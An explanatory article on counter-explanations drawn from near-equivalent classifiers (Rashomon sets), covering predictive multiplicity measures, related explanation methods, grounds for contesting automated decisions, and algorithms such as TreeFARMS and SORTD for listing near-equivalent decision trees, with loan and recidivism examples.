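# Counter-explanations from near-equivalent models: showing the strongest case against a classifier's prediction

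## Interpretable classifiers, near-equivalent models and counter-explanations

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. Developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to new cases. Often many different classifiers fit the same past cases about equally well, but they can disagree about a new one. A counter-explanation explains the prediction of an equally good classifier that assigns the case to a different class. The user sees it beside the explanation of the original classifier's prediction.

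In an invented loan case, a lender has two short decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. Each tree is correct for 72% of past borrowers, but they disagree about one applicant. The first predicts that she will default, because she uses 85% of her credit limit, which is above the tree's threshold of 60%, and her eight-year credit history is shorter than ten years. The second predicts that she will repay, because she has made no late payments in the last two years and has applied for credit only once in the last six months, which is within the tree's limit of three applications.

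The lender happens to use the first tree and turns her down. The first tree is therefore the reference model, the one whose prediction the user receives. Its explanation is the path that led to "default" (heavy use of credit and a short history). The second tree is an opposing model for this applicant, and its path (no late payments and few new applications) is the counter-explanation.

The accuracy figure is realistic. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used 23 credit-history features that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition to predict default. Seven methods, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, were 70% to 74% accurate on held-out borrowers, and a single tree with seven end points (leaves) reached about 72%. Yet the models relied on different features. Scrambling an external risk score raised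 the loss of the boosted trees (many small trees added together) by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling the burden of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and that of the boosted trees by 3%.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The lender's two trees need no separate explanation, because anyone can follow the path. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In the usual set-up a developer looks for the model f in a class F that minimises

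(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

where z₁ to zₙ are the past cases and C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a simpler model. For a tree the penalty is typically the number of leaves. Other interpretable forms for data in tables are scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, and generalized additive models, which have one curve per variable and sum the readings. Images need something else, since a model that used only a handful of pixels would be simple without being understandable. There, some interpretable neural networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images.

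A post hoc explanation comes from a second method applied afterwards, usually to a model too complicated to read. LIME, a common one, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case and reports the features with the largest weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation cannot be wholly faithful, because a wholly faithful one would equal the original model, which nobody would then need. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation in terms of race could reproduce most of the predictions while describing a calculation the model never performs.

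The problem doubles for counter-explanations. If a post hoc method highlights different features for two models, the difference may lie in the models or in the two approximations. Existing tests of faithfulness may not settle which, because they can disagree about the same explanation, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. Comparing two tree paths avoids this problem because each path is faithful to its model, but a path doesn't necessarily describe the world accurately. Heavy credit use is why the first tree predicts default, but neither tree shows whether it will make this applicant default.

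### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this phenomenon the "Rashomon effect" after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the term for the existence of many different equations, within one class, that have about the same minimum error rate. For example, a statistician looking for the best five of 30 variables in a linear regression has about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Breiman set out three possible equations with errors within 1% of each other; together they use fourteen variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation. Similarly, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon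 Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes the effect as one of Breiman's key arguments against statisticians who assume that a fitted model reveals how nature generated the data.

Later work turned the effect into a set with a precise boundary. In the form that Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives, F is a class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, and f* is the model in F with the smallest loss. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is then

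R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If the best tree misclassifies 28% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree in the class with an error of 29% or less. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, lists several other names for the set, including "set of good models", "set of competing models" and "ε-level set".

The class F determines which opposing models can exist. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) counts about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four on 20 yes-or-no features. That count assumes that each continuous variable has already been cut at a few thresholds. Heile and colleagues found that coarse cuts can miss many near-equivalent trees and the conflicts among their predictions. For example, if credit use can be cut only at 60%, the set excludes a tree that cuts at 90% and so groups the applicant with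 the lighter users.

The model class also determines what "equally good" means. Breiman thought that simpler models were less accurate. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests of many trees F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. Rudin and colleagues dispute this trade-off for many problems with tabular data, and their FICO results support them on that dataset. Where Breiman is right, though, short trees may match each other in accuracy while all being less accurate than the best model of any kind. The opponent would then be "equally good" only in comparison with other models in its class.

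Whether two models count as "equally good" depends on the loss and the data used to measure it. Heile and colleagues score a tree by its misclassified cases plus a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of five, a tree with one extra leaf must make five fewer errors to score as well, so two trees can have the same error rate and only one of them qualify. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, warn that models close to the optimum of a convenient substitute loss may differ a good deal from models close to the lowest error rate. They measure error on the training data, whereas *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data. It also starts from a satisfactory reference model, not necessarily the best one, and if that model is mediocre, the set will include opposing models that are no better.

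The tolerance ε sets how much worse an opponent may be. Some authors add ε to the best value, and others multiply the best value by (1 + ε). *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) multiplies, so with a best value of 0.28 and ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.2828, whereas adding would give 0.29. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, because a model slightly behind in training may do better later. A tiny difference in training error is therefore a poor reason to exclude a model. A developer can estimate the tolerance needed by refitting on different portions of the data.

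The set can grow very quickly with the tolerance ε. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), its size for N cases is B(ε)ᴺ, where B rises from 1 to 2 as ε increases. The paper also gives an approximation that is close to the exact values for small ε, and at ε = 0.01 it puts B at about 1.2. For 100 cases, that gives about 75 million different patterns of predictions if the developer places no limit on the form of the classifier.

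### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee a counter-explanation, because its members may use different variables and still predict the same class for everyone. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) stresses that the overlap in predictions is what matters. The conflict may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. Marx and colleagues call it predictive multiplicity when near-equivalent models give conflicting predictions, and they measure it in two ways. In both measures, h₀ is the reference model, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

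Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the reference model:

α(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h in R(ε)} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it:

δ(ε) = max_{h in R(ε)} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Ambiguity allows a different opponent for each case, while discrepancy holds one opponent fixed. Suppose that the set contains just three trees, with A as the reference model, and that the data are five past borrowers:

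| Borrower | Outcome | Tree A (reference) | Tree B | Tree C | Does B or C disagree with A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | repaid | default | repay | repay | both |
| 2 | repaid | repay | default | repay | B |
| 3 | defaulted | default | default | repay | C |
| 4 | repaid | repay | repay | repay | neither |
| 5 | defaulted | default | default | default | neither |

Each tree gets one of the five borrowers wrong, so all three have an error of 20% and belong to the set even at ε = 0. Tree B disagrees with A on borrowers 1 and 2, and tree C disagrees with A on borrowers 1 and 3, so discrepancy is 2/5, or 40%. At least one of B and C disagrees with A on each of borrowers 1, 2 and 3, so ambiguity is 3/5, or 60%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the reference model's error, plus ε, because when two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong.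 Here that limit is 40%, so these trees disagree as much as their accuracy allows.

Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely on real data. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict rearrest for 5,380 people in the COMPAS data, which are named after a risk score that US courts use. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. These measures limit how many people can be shown a counter-explanation. In the COMPAS data, a system that chooses an opposing model separately for each person could find one for at most 44% of people, and a system that uses the same second model for everyone could do so for at most 17%. A casual search will find fewer. When the same researchers fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a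 discrepancy of 7%, so failing to find an opposing model does not show that none exists.

When two models disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share δ of cases and the opponent's error rate exceeds the reference model's by at most ε, the opponent is right on at least (1 − ε/δ)/2 of the disputed cases. In the COMPAS example, the opponent that disagreed most with the reference model erred on 34.5% of test cases, against 33.4% for the reference model. The two disagreed on 15.1% of test cases, so the opponent was right on about 46% of those.

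That figure is an average, and the opponent may do much worse around a particular case. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes a method that exploits this. It takes the pair of models that disagree most, tests on held-out data which of the two does worse where they disagree, and corrects that model's predictions there. Repeating this over many pairs often brought disagreement close to zero. The method is meant to remove the conflicts that a counter-explanation displays, but it also exposes a weakness in the definition of near-equivalence, because two models can be near-equivalent over a whole dataset even when one is clearly worse on a small part of it.

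Both measures need an adjustment when a model outputs a risk instead of a class. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict when a competing model moves a person's estimated risk by at least a chosen amount. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that ambiguity cannot fall as the tolerance ε grows, because a larger ε can only add competing models. An ambiguity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its ε is also reported.

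### Counter-explanations and their neighbours

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) introduced the idea in *Dissenting Explanations*. Given two classifiers f and g and a case x, they call an explanation of g's prediction a dissenting explanation if f(x) ≠ g(x). Their formal definition does not require either model to be interpretable, or g to be as accurate as f, although they are interested in models with similar accuracy. Their experiment with hotel reviews used a linear classifier with 87% accuracy as the reference model and a neural network with 79% accuracy as the opponent, with LIME explaining both. A counter-explanation in the strict sense also requires g to belong to the Rashomon set. With a tolerance of one percentage point or less, the eight-point gap in accuracy would exclude the neural network.

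A counterfactual explanation keeps the model and changes the input, whereas a counter-explanation keeps the input and changes the model. From a counterfactual, the refused applicant might learn that the first tree would have predicted repayment if she had used 55% of her credit limit. This shows her what to change, but it assumes the first tree's reasoning is sound. Multiplicity can also make counterfactual advice unreliable. Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactuals from one model in a Rashomon set often fail on another, so an applicant who pays down her cards could still be refused if the lender has replaced the tree in the meantime.

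The runner-up class of a single model involves neither change. Suppose that 60 of the 100 past borrowers who reached the applicant's leaf defaulted. The tree then gives repayment a 40% chance, but it contains no separate reasons for repayment, since the same two tests lead to both probabilities. A points score can list the features that count for repayment as well as those that count against it, but they are all entries in one calculation that came out at "default". Post hoc methods may not even show different evidence for each class. Rudin shows saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network draws on, that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The distinction also seems to matter to users. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw one model's evidence for both classes followed more of its wrong predictions than participants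 who saw a second model's opposing explanation.

Models can also make the same prediction for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. A third tree that predicted default because the applicant had recently moved house would give the lender another argument for refusal, so it couldn't be used as a case against the first tree's prediction.

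### Why near-equivalent models exist

Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones, and the type of cause affects whether a conflict between two models will last. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, and their effect fades as data accumulate. Noise also has an indirect effect, because it makes overfitting easier and so pushes developers towards simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the models tends to perform close to the best. Structural causes persist however many cases the developer collects. The loss may have several equally low points, or the data may lack a fact that would separate the models. If the lender never records how secure an applicant's job is, another million rows of the same kind may leave the two trees tied. Procedural causes are the developer's own choices, such as a random starting point, stopping the training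 early, or a limit on tree size that excludes the best model and leaves many that come close to it. In practice the causes mix, and Parikh considers it difficult to trace a given conflict cleanly to the problem or to the algorithm.

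## What a counter-explanation adds to a single explanation

A lender who already shows the path through one tree can use a near-equivalent model to show a second, but needs a reason to do so. Reingold and colleagues treat an explanation as an argument for the prediction it accompanies, and they worry that people who hear only that argument will accept the prediction whether or not it is right. They compare the decision-maker to a judge, who hears both parties before ruling, and argue that a loan officer or a doctor should also hear the case against the prediction.

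Whether an explanation is only an argument depends on the task. If a program explains its solution to a maze by drawing the route, anyone can trace the route and confirm the answer. Reingold and colleagues call such tasks verifiable and set them aside in favor of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, where no set of highlighted words can prove that a review is fake. Loan decisions are similar, since even an exact path through a decision tree is only an argument that the applicant will default.

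The evidence that people follow explained predictions is mixed. Reingold and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They also cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance, perhaps because people could check them. Their own experiment did not establish that adding a single explanation increases agreement with wrong predictions. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) reviews further studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because participants paid them little attention. If inattention is the cause, it is also a problem for counter-explanations, since people can ignore those too.

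Miller warns that these studies mostly used general participants with little at stake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested experts making real decisions. Admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 that came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the data cannot rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would be a quarter of these applicants' admission rate of about 4%. The officers saw no explanations with the scores, and they had recommendation letters that neither model had used. Overreliance may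 therefore be a greater danger for users who have little information besides the model's output.

Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions when they consider the case against their first conclusion. Miller cites a study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixed on an initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A counter-explanation supplies such evidence, but the trainees looked for theirs, and evidence may help less when people haven't sought it themselves.

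The comparison with a court is also imperfect. Opposing parties can bring different evidence and answer questions, but the lender fitted both trees to the same past borrowers, and the user can't question either tree. The user therefore has to rely more on what they already know. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, also want explanations that question models, and suggest contrasting the model in use with a challenger from the Rashomon set. But they have model developers in mind, and doubt that every end user wants to decipher explanations.

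### Contradictory explanations from equally good models

A single explanation can also change when a lender or insurer switches to a near-equivalent model, a weakness that does not depend on how people respond to the explanation. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured the size of this change on three datasets, covering missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency and car-insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models of three types and kept the best 3%. They also trained 100 copies of the best configuration that differed only in their random seed.

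They then explained the predictions for 1,000 people with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins a combination of the others. A positive value means that the feature raised the predicted risk, and a negative value means that it lowered it. Brunet and colleagues compared the five largest values for every pair of models. They counted a disagreement if the two lists differed in their features or signs, and a contradiction if a feature in either list raised the risk in one model and lowered it in the other. With the training data as the reference for the Shapley values, the average rates were:

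| Dataset | Models compared | Disagreement | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card | best 3% | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| Credit card | different seeds | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Delinquency | best 3% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Delinquency | different seeds | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Car insurance | best 3% | 89.2% | 23.6% |
| Car insurance | different seeds | 60.9% | 0.6% |

The decisions were much more stable. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, two models disagreed on between 4% and 13% of decisions. Explanations varied more because they depend on how the prediction changes around the case, while accuracy depends only on the predictions. Two curves can pass through the same point with opposite slopes. Brunet and colleagues show that a coefficient in a linear model can change sign most easily when its feature varies little and its best-fitting value is near zero. Correlated features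 make this easier still, because a change in one coefficient can offset a change in the other.

A lender who shows only one explanation should therefore be clear about its scope. It is accurate to say "this tree predicted default because of your heavy credit use", but the tree can't support the broader claim that "you are a bad risk because of your heavy credit use". The lender also can't assume that the models' explanations agree when their uncertainty about a person's prediction is low. In two of the three datasets, uncertainty and agreement were almost uncorrelated.

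*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such conflicts as a reason to question whether explanations are faithful. Brunet and colleagues point out that faithful explanations may also conflict, because an accurate explanation should change when the model does.

Most of these conflicts would never produce a counter-explanation, because the two models make the same prediction. So the results are stronger evidence against relying on one explanation than for using counter-explanations in particular.

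### Three cheaper options

A second model takes work to find and check, so it has to offer something the lender could not get from the first. The simplest alternative is a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated if, among the applicants it gives a 60% risk, about 60% default. The loan officer can see from a figure like this that the prediction is far from certain, which may be all she needs. But the figure comes without reasons, and a second calibrated model may give the same applicant a very different one.

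Suppose 60% of past borrowers with heavy credit use and short histories defaulted, but only 30% of past borrowers with no recent late payments and few applications did. The applicant belongs to both groups, so the first tree gives her a 60% risk and the second gives her 30%, and both can be calibrated. Something similar happened in practice with the two admissions models, which had close admission rates at each score even though they scored most applicants differently.

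*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with separating uncertainty in a given model's prediction from uncertainty about which plausible model to choose. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) likewise treats predictive multiplicity as a distinct dimension of uncertainty. A predicted probability can also be arbitrary. George, Needell and Ustun note in *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) that models meant to predict probabilities are trained on yes-or-no outcomes, and that a different set of outcomes could have led to a different estimate for the same person.

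The lender could instead list the evidence against the prediction from the same model. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do this with the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure. For a hypothesis h (here, default), its opposite h̄ (repayment) and a piece of evidence e, the weight is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h̄) ]

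It is positive if the evidence is more common among people who default and negative if it is more common among people who repay. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of h given e = log prior odds of h + woe(h : e)

Suppose one in three past borrowers defaulted, so the prior odds of default are 1 to 2. The base-2 logarithm of these odds is −1, and adding 1 to it doubles the odds.

| Fact about the applicant | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Weight for default |
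| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses over 60% of her credit limit | 60% | 20% | +1.58 |
| Credit history under ten years | 60% | 30% | +1.00 |
| No late payments in two years | 30% | 60% | −1.00 |

The weights add up to 1.58, and the prior brings the total down to 0.58. That makes the odds of default 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. Adding the weights assumes that the three facts are independent within each group. If they are not, the lender has to calculate each weight given the facts already counted, and a fact's weight may depend on when it is counted.

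The table shows the officer that the clean payment record halves the odds of default, which is not enough to change the prediction. It also separates the prior from the evidence, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues value because people often neglect base rates. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed could use their tool, although some struggled with the idea of a prior. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) applies the measure to explanations from other methods.

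A list of weights like this cannot show the officer that the model has weighed the evidence badly. The model treats heavy credit use as tripling the odds of default for everyone. The second tree predicts repayment for this applicant without checking her credit use, which suggests that heavy use may matter less for people who pay on time.

*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) builds opposing evidence into the classifier itself. Stored training cases act as arguments, which support cases with the same label and attack cases with a different one. Neural networks set each case's starting strength and the weight of each link. A new case attacks the stored cases that are irrelevant to it. The classifier then repeatedly updates each case's strength by adding the weighted strengths of the cases that support or attack it to its starting strength. Attacks have negative weights, and strength cannot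 fall below zero. For example, a stored truck that starts at 1 falls to 0.1 after an attack of weight −0.9 from a new image of strength 1. Each class has one target argument, and the classifier predicts the class whose target ends up strongest.

In one example, the classifier predicted "ship" for a new image that attacked only one of the stored ships and all except one of the stored trucks. A user can look at the remaining truck and judge whether the new image resembles it. The method also loses little accuracy. In Gould and Toni's tests, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was more than 1.5 points below that of a comparable neural network on only one of nine datasets. It beat decision trees on all six tabular datasets, though by less than a point on two of them. But the link weights come from features inside a neural network, so the user can see which cases attack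 which others but not what differences the network found between them. As with the weight of evidence, the remaining truck is evidence that the same model has already outweighed.

A counterfactual explanation, the third option, tells the applicant what would have changed the prediction. Miller objects that it gives no reason to think the alternative prediction is right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a related objection precise. If the tree refuses an applicant who uses 61% of her credit limit and approves an otherwise identical person who uses 59%, she might reasonably argue that they should receive the same decision. If she is right, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the other person's approval. The counterfactual thus reveals an error near her case without showing that her own refusal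 is wrong. It is more useful to an applicant who accepts the decision and wants a different one next time, provided the lender keeps the same model.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what evidence would justify reversing a decision. They judge the decision by the decision-maker's own rule, such as lending whenever an applicant's probability of repayment, given their features, is above a threshold τ. A refusal is then "epistemically incorrect" if the true probability is above τ, whatever the model estimated.

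Three kinds of evidence can warrant a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity. Another is an incorrect feature value, such as a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name. The third is relevant evidence that was not in the model's input, such as early drafts from a student accused of cheating.

Their argument for including multiplicity is short. Suppose that the lender builds 100 models by the same process, varying only choices that it has no good reason to make one way or the other, such as the random seed. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If approval is correct under the lender's rule, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30% are. Either way, the process had at least a 30% chance of producing a wrong decision. In general,

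P(wrong decision for x) ≥ min{ P(approve x), P(refuse x) }

where the probabilities are taken over the models that the process could have produced.

This bound shows that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, and that the lender had no better grounds for using a model that refused her than for using one that approved her. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the bound would hold even if refusal were correct and every mistake were an approval.

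The bound also requires models drawn at random, without regard to the applicant. A search for a counter-explanation looks for a model that disagrees about her, so finding one does not show whether 30% of good models disagree or one in a million. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they share the developer's background knowledge. A tree within ε of the best loss might not qualify. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report how much the models disagree. A counter-explanation would add the reasons for the disagreement, which might help the applicant find an incorrect record or a fact the lender had missed.

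Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to know when equally good models disagree about their case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in the context of credit scoring. Recital 71 of the GDPR also calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors. Freiesleben and colleagues infer that the right to an explanation should arguably cover the uncertainty in a person's own case, including such disagreement between models.

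This is a proposed reading, since neither provision mentions competing models. The words "based solely" might also exclude cases where a loan officer weighs two explanations and makes her own decision. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several models that must all meet the same fairness standards would be a burden, but argue that without evidence from these models, the right to contest could become meaningless. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that model multiplicity made hiring predictions more arbitrary for racial minorities, and argues that courts should treat this as prima facie discrimination.

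Multiplicity is also relevant to only some disputes. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank might explain refusing a loan by citing the applicant's high debt-to-income ratio, and justify the refusal by citing its responsible lending policy. The applicant's second tree could help her dispute the prediction that she will default, but to object to the policy, she would need a competing norm, such as fair lending.

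A counter-explanation adds far more when the models' estimates are widely spread than when they are all close to the threshold. Suppose τ is 50%. If the estimates range from 48% to 52%, the models give the applicant nearly the same risk, and their predictions differ only because the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. The officer could learn as much from a probability, and two opposing explanations would exaggerate the difference. A lender could reasonably answer that the disagreement shows only that the case is uncertain, and that it has to decide uncertain cases somehow. That answer is much weaker if half of the estimates are near 20% and half near 80%, because the models then give the applicant very different risks, which an average of 50% would hide. Freiesleben and colleagues count both situations as grounds for contesting a decision.

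Some of these conflicts are also avoidable. Like the method of Haghighat and colleagues, the algorithm tested in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) removes almost all disagreement between pairs of models. If the developer can resolve a disagreement with the available data, they should correct the models before asking a user to choose between them.

Disagreement between models also doesn't show which way to resolve a case. A near-equivalent model may reject an applicant whom the lender's model approved, and few people would want the lender to withdraw her loan for that reason. Reversing refusals but not approvals therefore requires a further principle. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* mentions the principle of resolving ambiguity in favour of the person concerned. This suits bail and credit better than cancer screening, where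 a missed tumour and an unnecessary biopsy both harm the patient.

### When a counter-explanation should help

A counter-explanation should be most useful when good models differ widely about a case and the user has relevant information that the models lack. A loan officer may know that the applicant's balance is high because she has just paid for a new roof, which makes the first tree's main reason less worrying. If the officer instead knows that the applicant is about to lose her job, the clean payment record in the second tree is less reassuring. An officer without such knowledge can trust the first tree less, but has little basis for judging when it is wrong unless someone has checked how often the opposing model is right in similar cases. Expertise may not be essential, however. The second explanation reduced overreliance among Reingold and colleagues' non-specialist participants without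 a significant loss of accuracy.

The user also needs time and the authority to disagree with the model. Miller recommends showing evidence for and against each option when a decision is infrequent, has medium or high stakes, and is one a person is accountable for. Miller expects weighing this evidence to take more effort than reading a recommendation, and accepts that some users may ignore it.

A counter-explanation is a poor choice when the user has to clear hundreds of routine cases a day or can check the answer directly. It also adds little when all the estimates lie close to the threshold. It could do harm when users already give a good model too little weight, because another reason for doubt may lead them to reject more of its correct predictions.

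## Finding the near-equivalent models for data in tables

To find a counter-explanation, a lender needs a set of near-equivalent models to search for one that disagrees about the applicant. Ordinary training returns only one model, and the method for finding others depends on the model class. For short decision trees, an algorithm can list every near-equivalent tree. For additive models, a formula describes roughly which coefficients give near-equivalent models. For rule sets, developers often have to sample. For most other models, they retrain many times and keep the models that perform well.

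### Listing every short decision tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set of short decision trees on real data. It scores a tree t by

Obj(t) = share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of leaves

and keeps every tree whose score is at most θ = (1 + ε) · Obj(t*), where t* is the best tree. Suppose the lender sets λ to 0.01, and its best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 28% of past borrowers. That tree scores 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32. With ε = 0.05, the limit θ is 0.336.

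An existing solver finds the best tree, which determines the limit. TreeFARMS then grows trees one split at a time and discards a partial tree once it can prove that no completed version would meet the limit. To prove this, it treats some leaves as final and assumes that further splits will classify all the other cases correctly. Suppose a partial tree has three leaves, and the two final ones misclassify 31% of all borrowers. Splitting the third leaf can't bring the score below 0.31 + 0.03 = 0.34, which is over the limit, so TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and every tree that would have grown from it.

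Two refinements make the test stricter. First, no tree can separate borrowers who have identical features but different outcomes, so the test counts the smaller group as unavoidable errors. If the two final leaves misclassify 28% of borrowers and the third contains an unavoidable 3%, the bound is again 0.34. Second, TreeFARMS stops splitting if the 0.01 added by another leaf would push the bound over the limit. None of these tests can remove a tree that qualifies, so the final list is complete.

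The list can still be enormous, so TreeFARMS stores shared parts only once and groups the many subtrees that cover the same cases and have the same score. In an example with ten cases, Xin and colleagues split the data in half. The left half has five possible subtrees in three groups, and the right half has three in two groups. These subtrees can be combined in 15 ways, but TreeFARMS has to check only six sums of scores. Five of these sums meet the limit, which gives 14 trees.

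With λ at 0.01 and ε at 10% (15% for the voting data), Xin and colleagues obtained sets of very different sizes:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Trees in the set | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |
| FICO credit data | 10,459 | 17 | about 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | about 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| Monk2, a small benchmark | 169 | 11 | about 106 million | 46 seconds |
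| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | about 440 million | 5 minutes |

The voting data have only one qualifying tree, so no counter-explanation exists for anyone within that class of trees at that tolerance. The set of trees for FICO took the longest to find although it is one of the smaller sets, because the running time also depends on how many partial trees the algorithm must rule out. For COMPAS, halving λ and raising ε to 15% produces about 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory. TreeFARMS can then draw trees at random with equal probability, because it records how many trees each group contains.

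### Faster searches and early stopping

The developer must set a tolerance, ε, before running TreeFARMS, which can sort the trees only after finding them all. If ε is too large, the search may run out of time or memory before finding the best trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* presents SORTD, an algorithm that outputs trees in order of score, starting with the best. The developer can stop it after a set time or number of trees and still have a valid Rashomon set, with a smaller tolerance than planned.

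SORTD keeps an ordered list of subtrees for each side of a split. Suppose the two best on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. Leaving aside the leaf penalty, the best combination scores 0.20. The next-best combination uses the second-best subtree on one side, so it scores either 0.42 or 0.50. SORTD outputs the tree that scores 0.42, keeps the other in a queue, and computes further subtrees only as needed. To speed up the last two levels of a tree, it counts once how often each pair of features occurs in each class, then calculates the errors of every two-level tree from those counts without going back to the data.

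Across 30 datasets, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. For depth-five trees on the FICO data, with a smaller leaf penalty of 0.001 and sets of up to a million trees, SORTD took 2 seconds and TreeFARMS took 32. On a dataset with 17,898 cases and 57 features, SORTD took 140 seconds, while TreeFARMS did not finish within the 300-second limit even at depth four.

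The ordering is particularly useful for counter-explanations because the lender can check each tree's prediction for the applicant as it arrives and stop at the first that disagrees, knowing that no opposing tree in the class has a better score. Stopping after a fixed number of trees is riskier, since the first tree to oppose a particular decision might be number 5,000. In the SORTD experiments, the best 100 trees gave much the same five most important features as the best 10,000 on 26 of 29 datasets, but feature importance summarizes many trees and doesn't show whether any one of them opposes a particular decision.

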